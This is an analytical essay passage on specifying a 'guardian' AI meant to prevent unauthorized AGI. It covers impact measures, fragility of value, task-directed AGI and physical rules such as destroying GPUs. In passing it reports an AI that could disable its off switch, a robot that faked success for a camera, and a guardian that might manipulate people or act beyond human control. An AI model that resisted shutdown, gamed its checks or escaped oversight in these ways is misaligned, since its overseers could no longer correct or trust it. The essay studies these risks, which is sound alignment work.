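R is the reward for the task, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and the sum runs over all of them. Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the AI could achieve auxiliary goal *i* after taking the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals and could score 10 and 6 on them if it did nothing. If it smashes a vase to take a shortcut, it could score only 7 and 5. The average change is 2, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and the robot will walk around the vase unless the shortcut adds more than 1 to its reward.

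The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. An AI can achieve more of almost any goal if it disables its off switch, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from doing so. A planning agent using AUP passed every test in five small grid worlds, including one with an off switch. Turner and his coauthors chose the auxiliary goals at random and report that five were enough. They suggest this is because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. Spilled paint, for instance, gets in the way of many plans for a factory floor.

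In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved on to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells. The reward ignored damage to green cells, which the researchers counted as a side effect. They used only one auxiliary goal, which a program generated from random exploration. The table compares the AUP agent with an ordinary one.

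| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns in a still world | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns from a still world | About the same | About 75% |
| Create patterns with more green cells around | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

These results are impressive for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. They also varied a lot between tasks, and the agent stopped moving when the researchers set λ high enough. A simpler penalty on every changed cell often avoided more damage in the still worlds, but an agent with this penalty usually earned no reward once new cells appeared at random. The guardian's world is most like the task with random new cells, because people change things in it without asking the guardian.

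### How the baseline brings values back

The formula doesn't refer to what people care about, but somebody has to choose the baseline. Like the choice of default action in the definitions of harm, this choice can determine what counts as interference. The experiments suggest how each baseline might affect a guardian.

| Baseline | What the guardian might do |
|---|---|
| The world on launch day | Stop people from making irreversible changes of any kind |
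| The world if it had never acted | Stop an AGI, then bring about some of what the AGI would have done |
| Doing nothing at this moment | Leave old surveillance running, because removing it counts as an impact |

If the guardian measures change against the world on launch day, it favors people who like the world as it was, since a guardian that tries to prevent irreversible change might object to a new religion as much as to a collapsed dam. If it instead measures change against a world in which it never acted, it has a motive to undo its own success. For example, after stopping an AGI that would have bankrupted an oil company, the guardian might bankrupt the company itself.

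The stepwise baseline avoids these problems but creates another. The guardian would incur one penalty for installing a camera in somebody's kitchen. Leaving the camera there would bring no further penalty, but taking it down would, because that changes what the guardian can do. Lindner and colleagues argue that undoing an effect is sometimes desirable. For example, a robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. They want a baseline that permits such repairs without encouraging the robot to undo the purpose of its task. To build one, the designers have to know which effects are part of that purpose.

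Doing nothing isn't always safe either. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so Krakovna and colleagues note that a driving agent whose actions are compared with doing nothing wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A guardian on permanent watch is in a similar position whenever an AGI is close to completion, because almost anything the guardian does to people will look minor compared with letting the AGI destroy the world.

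### What the measure should count

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose AI is penalized by the weight of the waste it releases. One process produces a lot of harmless oxygen and another a little poison, so the AI chooses the poison. Changing λ, the strength of the penalty, doesn't help, because the AI shuts down the plant if λ is high and still chooses the poison if λ is low. The designers have to tell the AI that poison is worse than oxygen. Lindner and colleagues conclude that current impact measures still need some notion of how good or bad an impact is, and that nobody has worked out how to specify it.

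A guardian that counts physical changes could make the same mistake with people. Closing a chip factory would affect electricity use, shipping and probably the Shanghai stock exchange, while secretly reading every engineer's messages might barely change any of Armstrong and Levinstein's variables. Armstrong and Levinstein also propose undetectability as a sign of low impact, because a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace probably had very little effect. By that standard, secretly erasing a scientist's memory would count as having less impact than arguing with her in public.

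AUP has a different bias because it protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* observes. Imprisoning an innocent engineer takes away most of her options but may hardly affect the guardian's. The designers could include other people's goals among the auxiliary ones, but they would have to decide whose to include and how much weight to give each. Krakovna and colleagues likewise suggest giving more weight to states that people value, and learning the weights from human feedback.

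### Impact measures since 2025

Recent work has made these choices more explicit. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only negative effects, which the agent identifies by estimating the value of imagined situations. This would solve the problem of the chemical plant if the estimates were right. It also makes the measure depend directly on a view of what is good.

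In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) adapts AUP to an AI that can't observe everything, by comparing what the AI believes about its options before and after acting. Low impact is fourth of the five goals he ranks, below deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and above usefulness. His proofs don't depend on a particular set of auxiliary goals, which supports the idea that designers needn't choose them very carefully. But in his one-round model, the best policy has no measured impact and always waits for a human decision, so a guardian that followed it could do very little to a laboratory that refused to stop.

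*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* discusses an earlier method by Saisubramanian and others that uses the opposite order. Their agent puts its task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can without losing more than a fixed amount of performance. A guardian with this order would sacrifice any amount of privacy to enforce its prohibition, while one with Nayebi's order would let someone build an AGI to avoid a small disturbance. Most people would probably want something in between, which requires an exchange rate between enforcing the prohibition and avoiding side effects.

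All this work is also far from real-world use. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), impact measures apply only to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, mainly because they require an agent to observe the state of its environment. Nayebi's version removes that requirement in theory, and a superintelligence could observe far more than today's agents. In either case, the guardian would still need a way to decide which of its observations matter.

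### Is a rough measure enough?

Critics argue that nobody can define low impact without a lot of information about human values. Any action moves countless atoms, and only human values determine which few of those changes matter. If the critics are right, designers can't use an impact measure to avoid describing what people care about, because they need that description to build the measure.

The opposite view is that a rough measure is enough. Armstrong and Levinstein don't need to define the Shanghai stock exchange, since any signal from a particular wire can serve as one of their billions of variables. Turner's experiments suggest that preserving a few arbitrary abilities can protect things the designers never mentioned. The worst outcomes are also so extreme that a crude scale should register them. An AI that covers the planet with computers will change the air pressure in Dhaka, regardless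 of what anyone values.

I find the case for a rough measure convincing for very large physical changes.

 

A measure of lost options will detect destruction even without data on what people want, because destroying things reduces what almost anybody can do. It may miss a lie, a secret search or an erased memory, since these can leave nearly every physical option open, and a guardian would probably have many uses for such methods. A measure that is wrong by a factor of ten is still accurate enough to distinguish a visit to one laboratory from the dismantling of the world's power grid, but not to reliably determine whether putting a camera in every kitchen is a smaller interference than closing every physics department.

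The rough measure also suits an AI with one small job better than it suits a guardian responsible for the whole planet. Designers could still use it to cap the guardian's total impact. They could also add a list of forbidden methods, such as killing people or altering their memories, in which the value judgments would at least be explicit.

Setting the ceiling would itself be dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then reducing it until the AI becomes useful. They warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might skip the safe range. The guardian's designers might not get a second try. There may also be no safe range to find. If Bostrom is right that some technologies leave no alternative to watching nearly everyone, any ceiling low enough to forbid that surveillance will also keep the guardian from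 doing its job.

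## Does the fragility of value apply to a narrow prohibition?

Yudkowsky has argued since 2007 that no short goal is safe to give to a sufficiently powerful optimizer. If his argument covers prohibitions, a guardian told to "prevent unauthorized AGI" could cause a disaster by damaging everything the rule leaves out, even if its designers had settled the meaning of every word. The argument rests on two theses that are easy to confuse.

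### Complexity and fragility

Complexity of value is the thesis that what humans care about cannot be compressed into a few simple rules. Fragility of value is the thesis that leaving out even a small part of human values can produce an outcome most people would find unacceptable. Neither implies the other. A photograph of a forest is complex, but people can still recognize the forest if a twentieth of the pixels are missing. A telephone number is fragile despite being simple, because a caller who gets one digit wrong won't reach the right person.

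Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives two reasons to believe that value is complex. The first is that people value many things that don't reduce to each other. The philosopher William Frankena's list includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Freedom, for example, doesn't reduce to happiness. A weak AI with the goal of making people happy might give them a little more freedom, but a powerful one could produce more happiness by making an enormous number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all.

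The second reason is a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and Arbital says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true share is far smaller, around 1 in 10²⁴, because each byte saved divides the number of possible descriptions by 256. However, human values aren't a random string. Evolution and culture produced them, and both leave patterns. This argument is a good reason to distrust any particular slogan about what people want, but it doesn't prove that no short description exists.

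The complexity of human values alone is not an objection to a guardian, because its designers aren't trying to describe everything people want. The fragility of those values is a more serious concern. In Arbital's illustration, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might create none of the value instead of 95 percent of it.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) gives three examples of AIs that lack some part of human values. An AI with nearly all human values except boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. An AI that valued the feeling of helping a friend, but not real friends, would produce only the feeling. An AI that valued real discoveries but not conscious experience might fill the universe with discoveries that nobody enjoys, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He claims that several such omissions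 would each ruin the future, not that every omission would.

In all three examples, the AI decides what the whole future contains. A guardian with no concept of boredom would make people's lives repetitive only if it interfered with how they spent their time.

Omissions are likely, partly because people don't know their own values very well. Muehlhauser and Helm argue this from psychology in a 2012 chapter on machine ethics. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other one. People missed most of the swaps, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. But the choice was trivial, and someone who can't explain his taste in faces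 can still be sure that he doesn't want to be killed. So the experiment is better evidence that people would write an incomplete list of their values than that they would forget the most important ones.

### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Someone in a wheelchair, whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, owns an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome happens. The device can't take instructions in English, so its owner identifies the mother with a photograph and specifies that she should be as far as possible from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

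The owner could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. The device also has a Regret Button, and the device makes any future in which somebody presses it extremely unlikely. In the story, a burning beam crushes the owner before the owner can press the button.

People tend not to foresee such results because they never consider methods they would find horrible. *value is complex and fragile*, an introductory web page, compares this to baking. Nobody tells a cook to leave out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas, and the list of such exclusions is endless. A complete request to rescue someone's mother would also have to rank the acceptable outcomes, including whether it is better for her to be alive but badly burned or unhurt but traumatized, and specify whether saving her is worth the life of the family dog or of a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concludes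 that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a 2024 note, he adds that this concerns what an AI would have to value, not what it could understand.

The rule "Nobody builds an unauthorized AGI" would be satisfied on a planet with no people, as would the Gatekeeper's ban, even though it looks safer than the rescue wish because it only requires that something not happen. A designer could add a Regret Button by telling the guardian to avoid complaints, but the guardian could comply by making it impossible for anyone to complain.

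How likely the explosion is depends on how extreme the request is, though. Suppose that without the device, a firefighter has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing the mother out within 20 minutes, while an explosion has a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her out. If the owner asks only that she be outside in 20 minutes, and the device preserves the relative chances of the futures that satisfy the request, the firefighter is 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the owner asks for her to be 100 meters away within five seconds, the explosion may be the only way. A modest request therefore avoids most of the bizarre outcomes but not the ordinary bad ones, because the firefighter could still carry her out dead.

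A guardian that had to make AGI fairly unlikely could similarly rely on familiar methods, such as inspections and licenses, while one that had to make it as unlikely as possible would have a reason to look for stranger ones. The comparison makes the designers' problem look a little easier than it is, because the device picks futures by their natural probability, whereas a superintelligence chooses its methods and could choose an unusual one even when a common one would do.

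### When an omitted good falls to its minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this worry as a theorem. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The designers give a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal.

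The first result is that if the robot reaches a final state, every attribute left out of its goal is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

This might be tolerable if the minimums were comfortable. The second result concerns when it becomes as bad as one likes. Let U(s) be the true value of a state *s*, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that resources allow it. The condition is that for every level *u*, the set of states with

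C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition holds exactly when, for any incomplete goal and any level of value, a low enough minimum for an omitted attribute guarantees that the robot will eventually drive true value down to that level or below.

A small example shows how much depends on the details. Suppose security, health, knowledge and friendship share a budget of 100, and each is worth the square root of what people spend on it:

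V = √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ + √x₄.

The rule mentions only security. The table also gives the total if each good is worth the natural logarithm of the spending instead.

| Spent on security | Spent on each other good | Value with square roots | Value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 19.0 | 11.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| 70 | 10 | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| 97 | 1 | 12.8 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | No lower limit |

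With square roots, an optimizer that spends everything on security destroys half the value. With logarithms, the loss is unbounded, because total value falls toward negative infinity as spending on any good approaches zero. The fragility thesis is roughly that human values resemble the logarithms. That seems right for food, since no amount of friendship makes up for having nothing to eat, but it is less obvious for adventure or a good reputation.

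The optimizer also helps at first, if people had been neglecting security. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in their example of a system that recommends online content. The system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its designers reward it for only two of these. Total value rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two they choose. Someone who judged a guardian by its first few years might therefore be too optimistic.

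### Can prevention be finished?

The theorem assumes that more of a named good always raises the robot's score. Suppose instead that security is complete at 25 and the guardian has no use for the other 75. Taking resources from knowledge no longer improves its score, so the first step of the proof fails. People can divide the remaining 75 equally among the other goods and get the full 20.

The guardian would be just as satisfied if somebody burned the 75, which would leave a total of 5. It has no reason to take or protect the other goods, so what happens to them depends on what people do and on any damage the guardian causes while securing the first 25. Such a guardian is still far better than an optimizer that wants everything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar possibility in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Some people hope that human wishes "saturate", meaning that selfish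 wants stop growing once people have enough, and he asks whether designers could make an AI's values saturate too.

Prevention may never be complete in this sense. Suppose an AGI is certain to be built if nobody spends anything on preventing it, and every 5 units of spending halve the chance. The guardian controls the budget, and whatever it doesn't spend on prevention is split equally among health, knowledge and friendship.

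| Spent on prevention | Chance of an AGI | Value of the other three goods |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 in 32 | 15.0 |
| 50 | About 1 in 1,000 | 12.2 |
| 75 | About 1 in 33,000 | 8.7 |
| 100 | About 1 in a million | 0 |

As with Asimov's inaction clause, a guardian that minimizes the chance can always lower it a little further by spending more, so it will spend all 100 units, and the theorem's assumption holds again. Even if an AGI would completely destroy the other three goods, someone who cared only about the expected value of those goods would want the guardian to stop at about 22 or 23 units and accept a chance of more than 4 percent.

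Prevention also has to continue, whereas a rescue ends once the mother is safe. A one-in-a-million chance of an unauthorized AGI each year would amount to about a 0.02 percent chance over Goertzel's 200 years, but 63 percent over a million years. A guardian with no end date therefore has a reason to reduce even a tiny annual risk.

Designers could give the guardian a target, such as keeping the annual chance below 1 in 10,000, and tell it to do nothing more once it meets the target. This would restore the case in which security is complete at 25. The guardian would still have to estimate the chance, and if it also had to be certain of its estimate, it could spend the rest of the budget looking for laboratories it might have missed. So the designers also need to limit how certain it must be.

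### Who controls everything the rule omits?

Defenders of a guardian can point out that Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that shapes the whole future. *Value is Fragile* compares giving up human control to letting go of a steering wheel. Valuable things exist only because somebody who values them works to create them. Under a guardian that only blocks AGI, billions of people would go on writing music and raising children.

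A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* argues that something can be plentiful even if nobody is maximizing it, just as people now produce a great deal of carbon dioxide without aiming to. The commenter suggests that people value autonomy mainly as a means to other things, in which case leaving it off an AI's list of ultimate goals might not matter. By the same reasoning, a guardian's silence about friendship does no harm as long as people have the time and freedom to make friends.

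The post argues that an AI would still create a good world if it maximized the sum of full human values and some other goal. It concludes that values are fragile while people are trying to define them, but fairly robust once somebody has spelled them out. This is encouraging for designers who want to add a prohibition to an AI that already has human values, but it doesn't help those who hope to use a prohibition instead of those values.

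The main counterargument is that a guardian able to stop a determined government anywhere on Earth from building an AGI would need to be stronger than every government, and then nobody could stop it from taking the other 75 units. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's description of a sovereign that could safely act without accepting any human input because it wants exactly what people would want on reflection. A guardian with only a prohibition would also act without human input, but it would lack the values that are supposed to make this safe.

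The guardian would also have a more direct reason to interfere with people than the AI in Yudkowsky's usual example, which turns the universe into paperclips. The paperclip maximizer harms people because it can use their atoms, whereas a guardian's job is to control what people do. Good schools, cheap electricity, private conversation and a large population all make it easier for someone to build an AGI. Some of these reduce security directly, in addition to competing with it for a budget. If every unit spent on knowledge raises the chance of an AGI, even a guardian with no use for the money has a reason to cut that spending.

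A reply in the discussion below Arbital's article separates two kinds of uncertainty. If people are unsure only about the best long-term destiny of humanity, an AI that carries out simple orders would avoid the problem, provided that good outcomes are easy to tell from catastrophic ones. But people may also not know how to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars. A guardian lets its designers put off the question of humanity's destiny, but it does little about the second uncertainty, since they still have to explain what counts as going too far to prevent something.

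I would therefore scrutinize the guardian's goal and methods rather than its definition of a good life. If it can meet a modest target by acting against a few projects, fragility is mostly irrelevant, because people remain in charge of the goods its goal omits. But a guardian that needs to control most of what people do is the kind of AI Yudkowsky's argument was about.

### Being able to correct the rule

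Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies for an incomplete goal. One is to keep every omitted attribute constant, which impact measures are meant to approximate. The other is to let people replace the robot's goal at regular intervals.

Replacement isn't enough by itself. Between two checks, a robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted good to gain a trace of a named one, so in the worst case people can only avoid a loss by switching it off immediately. They can do better if the robot never wastes resources. They should then name the goods that currently add the most value per unit of resources, and change the list before other goods would add more. In the example with square roots, they would name security while it receives 4 units and remove it by the time it reaches 25.

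The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how fast people respond, and it must not prevent them from changing its goal. A guardian with a permanent rule matches the original case, in which the goal is never replaced. Letting people amend the rule reduces the danger from omissions, but the designers then have to decide who may amend it.

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), AI researcher Katja Grace argues that if an AI doesn't take over abruptly, and people can still modify it or build new ones, what matters is whether they correct its mistakes faster than its influence grows. This is a strong reply to the fear that any small error in an ordinary AI will ruin the future. It is much weaker for a guardian, because a guardian must have enough influence to enforce its rule worldwide from the beginning.

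### How different is "slightly different"?

Carlsmith also cites Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special. An AI with no concern for consciousness differs from people in one respect, but an enormous one. Most small changes to a person's values might matter much less.

A goal that is close to the true one everywhere is safe. Suppose an AI's score for every possible world is within ε of the world's true value. The AI may overrate the world it chooses by up to ε and underrate the best world by up to ε, so its choice falls short of the best by at most 2ε. Errors become dangerous when the score is accurate for familiar worlds but badly wrong for some unfamiliar one.

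Two measures of value can agree over the options people normally consider but disagree over a much larger range. An AI that searches the larger range for the highest score by one measure may find an option that, by the true measure, is no better than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith describes this as the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. He says it isn't conclusive, and that its supporters need to explain much more about when and why the two measures stop agreeing.

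The argument is relevant to a guardian's choice of methods. Among familiar options, people who want to live safely and a guardian that wants to prevent AGI may both favor inspecting large data centers, but among all the things a superintelligence could do, the guardian may prefer a world without electricity. The prohibition doesn't even approximately measure human value, so the 2ε guarantee gives no reassurance unless other rules exclude most of the bad worlds.

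Carlsmith's argument about differences between people applies less directly to a guardian. He has friends who would happily accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life inside a machine that simulates one. If every small difference in values were fatal under extreme optimization, Yudkowsky would have as much to fear from these friends as from a paperclip maximizer, and nobody could trust anyone else with the future. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip maximizer. But a critic who did accept it would have to hold it equally against a sovereign built on somebody else's values, and a guardian at least doesn't give one person's values control of everything.

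*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, concerns a different loss. It argues that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, and that even a future most people would call a utopia could miss nearly all of it. One reason is that value may work like a product of many factors, so one low factor makes the whole product low. For example, ten factors at 90 percent each give a product of about 35 percent. If one of them falls to 10 percent, the product falls to about 4 percent.

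This kind of fragility wouldn't make a guardian kill anyone or take anyone's resources, and most of the shortfall could occur without a guardian. It matters if the prohibition is permanent and a much better future requires what the guardian forbids, a drawback Tegmark acknowledged for his Gatekeeper. A ban that ended after 200 years might prevent little of that future, but a permanent ban could prevent most of it, no matter how precisely the designers had defined AGI or how gently the guardian enforced the rule.

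## Can bounded tasks or physical definitions avoid the judgments?

A designer can specify the goal of painting every car on Earth pink without a theory of justice. Likewise, someone who wants to stop AGI might give an AI simple tasks involving physical objects, such as chips, and leave everything else to people. Yudkowsky has made much of the case for this approach, although his stories about wishes also did much to discredit short goals.

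### Why a task may be easier

A task-directed AI is a genie whose orders each take only a limited amount of effort. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives four reasons why it may be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users what they mean, before and during the work. Its designers can limit its powers, because most tasks don't take unlimited intelligence. Each of its tasks comes to an end. Finally, a description of one safe task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, may be simpler than a description of everything that matters. The article presents this as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

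The fourth reason bears most directly on hidden value judgments. In the discussion below the article, Yudkowsky gives the example of a genie that makes a burrito. The genie doesn't have to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, or whether making the burrito was truly the right thing to do.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, also sets a very low standard for success. He would accept an AGI that completed one decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all of the difficulty lies in getting any survivors at all, and says trolley problems are not an interesting part of it. By this standard, it hardly matters whether a guardian counts tear gas as a weapon or sets a casualty threshold at 50 or 100, because people could survive either choice. This is a powerful argument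 for narrow goals, but it works best if the AI finishes its job and people can then correct its mistakes.

Even a simple task takes some care to specify. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, lists what an AI would need to "just" paint all cars pink. It shouldn't paint everything pink to be sure of including every car, use white paint under pink light, or alter people's brains so that nobody notices. It shouldn't run anyone over or choose poisonous paint because it is cheaper. If someone presses the abort button, any machines it has built must stop too. It should also stop when the job is done reasonably well, which he calls mild optimization. Telling it to accept any good-enough result isn't sufficient, because it could get one by building a second AI that pursues the task as hard as it can.

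Some of these requirements need little knowledge of human values. A working abort button is the same for any task, whereas avoiding poisonous paint depends on caring about people's health. Yudkowsky hopes an impact measure can cover many such cases, since "big" should be easier to define than "bad".

Limiting the AI's powers is harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, points out that a general intelligence has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that its designers could build to different strengths. Extra power would also be useful to it for almost any task, so the designers would have to suppress power-seeking everywhere. A guardian is especially hard to limit because recognizing an AGI project from its early plans requires understanding how to build an AGI, which is the ability its designers would most like it not to use.

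### Staying close to the examples

Designers can also give an AI examples instead of a definition. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, someone has a category of numbers in mind that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. The simplest category that fits is "odd numbers", which also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. A conservative concept is still fairly simple but includes as little as possible, such as "odd numbers between 3 and 19" or the narrower "primes between 3 and 19". A list of the four known numbers would be narrower still, but it would exclude every other number.

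The article applies this to a genie that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. If none of the other objects contained botulinum toxin, the genie has no reason to add "not poisonous" to its concept of a burrito. Its designers could show it a burrito containing the toxin, but then it might use ricin, and after that a radioactive isotope. A conservative genie makes a sixth burrito much like the first five, which happened not to be poisonous, so the designers get a safe meal without thinking of every poison.

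A conservative planner treats methods the same way. It buys ingredients and cooks them instead of assembling the burrito with nanomachines. If an unusual step has an important advantage, the planner can flag it for a user to check. A guardian that had seen only inspections, fines and court orders would have to flag a plan to erase a scientist's memory.

Conservatism helps less with the prohibition itself. A burrito-maker needs only one good burrito, so it can ignore every doubtful one, but a guardian has to classify whatever other people build. A guardian with a conservative concept of an AGI will overlook unfamiliar designs, which are what anyone trying to evade it will choose. If its concept of a permitted program is conservative instead, it will block most new inventions.

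A commenter on the article suggests training a conservative classifier to minimize a penalty, roughly

100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity).

Here λ determines how much simplicity matters, and the factor of 100 makes wrongly including something 100 times as bad as wrongly leaving it out. Few people would object to that factor for burritos, but in a classifier for forbidden AGI projects, it would set how bad a wrongful stop is compared with a missed violation. This is the same value judgment that sets the guardian's threshold of evidence.

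It is also uncertain which concepts are simple. Another commenter, Emma Borhanian, asks whether "primes between 3 and 19" is simpler than the list of four numbers, since an AI would first need the idea of a prime. According to Arbital, a powerful search might also find a dangerous case even within a conservative concept.

### Asking the user

Sometimes the examples fit several sensible concepts. Yudkowsky describes an AI that learns from pictures of camouflaged tanks, all taken on sunny days, and pictures of empty forests, all taken on cloudy days. Its users might want it to detect tanks, sunshine or bright pixels, and bright pixels are the simplest explanation. He wants the AI to notice that more than one concept is plausible and ask its users which one they meant, for example by showing them a picture of a tank on a cloudy day.

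A guardian might learn about forbidden projects from examples that were all large and secret. When it found a small secret project, it could ask people whether that was forbidden too. The answer might require a value judgment, but people would make it about an actual case with the details in front of them, and they would never have to decide the thousands of cases that didn't arise. This is a substantial advantage over writing every answer into the rule before launch.

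Querying works only if the AI recognizes that it has something to ask. An AI that never considered the weather would classify the tanks with complete confidence. The way it asks can also influence the answer. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people's goals are partly undetermined and open to manipulation, so it is very hard to draw a principled line between advising people and manipulating them. An AI that asks its user about something they have never considered may create the preference it reports.

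### Naming chips or plutonium instead

Another way to avoid defining "AGI" or "weapon" is to name physical things that people need to make one. Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are chips that developers use to train large AI models. An AI told to destroy them wouldn't need to know what intelligence is.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses burning all the world's GPUs as a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would have to be to prevent anyone else from destroying the world with an AGI. When somebody proposes a way to make AI safe, he asks whether it would still work on an AI that powerful. He doesn't propose burning the GPUs, which he thinks would be needlessly difficult to align because nanomachines would have to find the chips in an incredibly complicated open environment. "GPU" is far easier to define than "AGI", but the machines would still have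 to avoid hurting people and leave hospitals working.

The AI must also care about the chips themselves rather than its evidence about them. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot. Instead, the robot held the block far from the slot, in a position that made it look inserted on camera. The researchers apparently fixed this by giving the robot its joint positions. Similarly, a guardian that relied on camera images could count chips as destroyed when they were only out of view.

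The table gives some rules about objects and the mistakes each might lead to.

| Rule | Harmless things it would include | Dangers it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy every GPU | Gaming computers and many medical and scientific machines | AI trained on ordinary processors or on chips made later |
| Destroy anything that performs over 10¹⁵ operations per second | Most large scientific computers and, by some estimates, human brains | Thousands of slower computers working together |
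| Allow no new system with more than one networked GPU | Clusters for making films or forecasting the weather | A very efficient AI on one chip, or a new kind of chip |
| Allow nobody to hold more than 8 kilograms of plutonium | Fuel for some civilian reactors | Uranium bombs, germs, or two allies with 7 kilograms each |

Exempting humans from the second rule would bring back the question of brain emulations. Fixed limits on computing also weaken as algorithms improve. Engineers would also adapt to any of the rules about chips. A commenter on AI researcher Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) expects people to find ways around the nanomachines' definition of "GPU". To stop them, the AI would have to determine what a new chip is for or could do, and would again need something like the original definition of AGI.

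Rules about objects work better for nuclear weapons. Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. This material is hard to make and has few everyday uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. People could still disagree about how much of the material research reactors may keep, but a guardian could find it without understanding anyone's intentions.

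Nobody has found an equivalent material for AGI. GPUs are currently the best way to train large models, but no law of physics makes them necessary, and almost every office contains a computer. Germs are even harder to control because they occur in nature and multiply. So the physical approach avoids most of the judgment only when the danger depends on a rare material with few other uses.

### Can an AI avoid harm without predicting people?

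Christiano and Yudkowsky discuss how much it helps to give an AI a narrow task in an exchange below Arbital's article on task-directed AI. Christiano favors "act-based" agents, which learn what people want in the short term, for instance by predicting which instructions they would give or which actions they would approve. He argues that designers could turn any safe genie into what he calls a pseudo-genie. When the original would consult a human, the pseudo-genie usually predicts the human's answer and acts on it, and only occasionally asks. The pseudo-genie should also be safe unless it predicts badly.

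He wants this because consulting people about every important decision soon becomes impractical. People may need advice from other AIs to make those decisions, and those AIs in turn need people to make decisions for them. If each decision required three others, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, decisions to make ten levels down.

Christiano also doubts that an AI could follow an order like "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call harm. An AI that can carry out the order well must already be good at such predictions, so it might as well use them for everything.

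Yudkowsky agrees that this is a core disagreement. He thinks designers can get much of the benefit of "do no harm" by telling the AI to avoid unnecessary effects and report any large ones it expects, so that people can check them. Such an AI would avoid many harmless effects and ask many pointless questions, but it wouldn't need a complete picture of harm. He thinks it more than 50 percent likely that a sovereign would be much harder to build than this kind of genie. But he allows that nearly all the difficulty may lie in getting an AI to do anything its designers specify, in which case a sovereign might be only 1 percent harder.

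Christiano replies that errors in predicting people needn't be catastrophic. He fully expects that a pseudo-genie wouldn't predict its user giving an order that leads to the user's death, since it doesn't take a subtle understanding of human values to see that the user would object. If the AI understands that human values are what humans want, he argues, its other mistakes will mostly be regrettable but temporary.

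Yudkowsky doesn't think Christiano has shown how to build an AI that kills people only if it predicts wrongly. An AI that searches for plans people would approve might correctly predict that they will mistakenly approve a plan that kills them. He also imagines ten barrels that only the human can look into. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI reasonably predicts that the human will say "red" for the tenth, but the tenth contains white ones. To the human, this prediction is an obvious blunder. The barrels represent questions of value whose answers don't follow from the answers people have already given.

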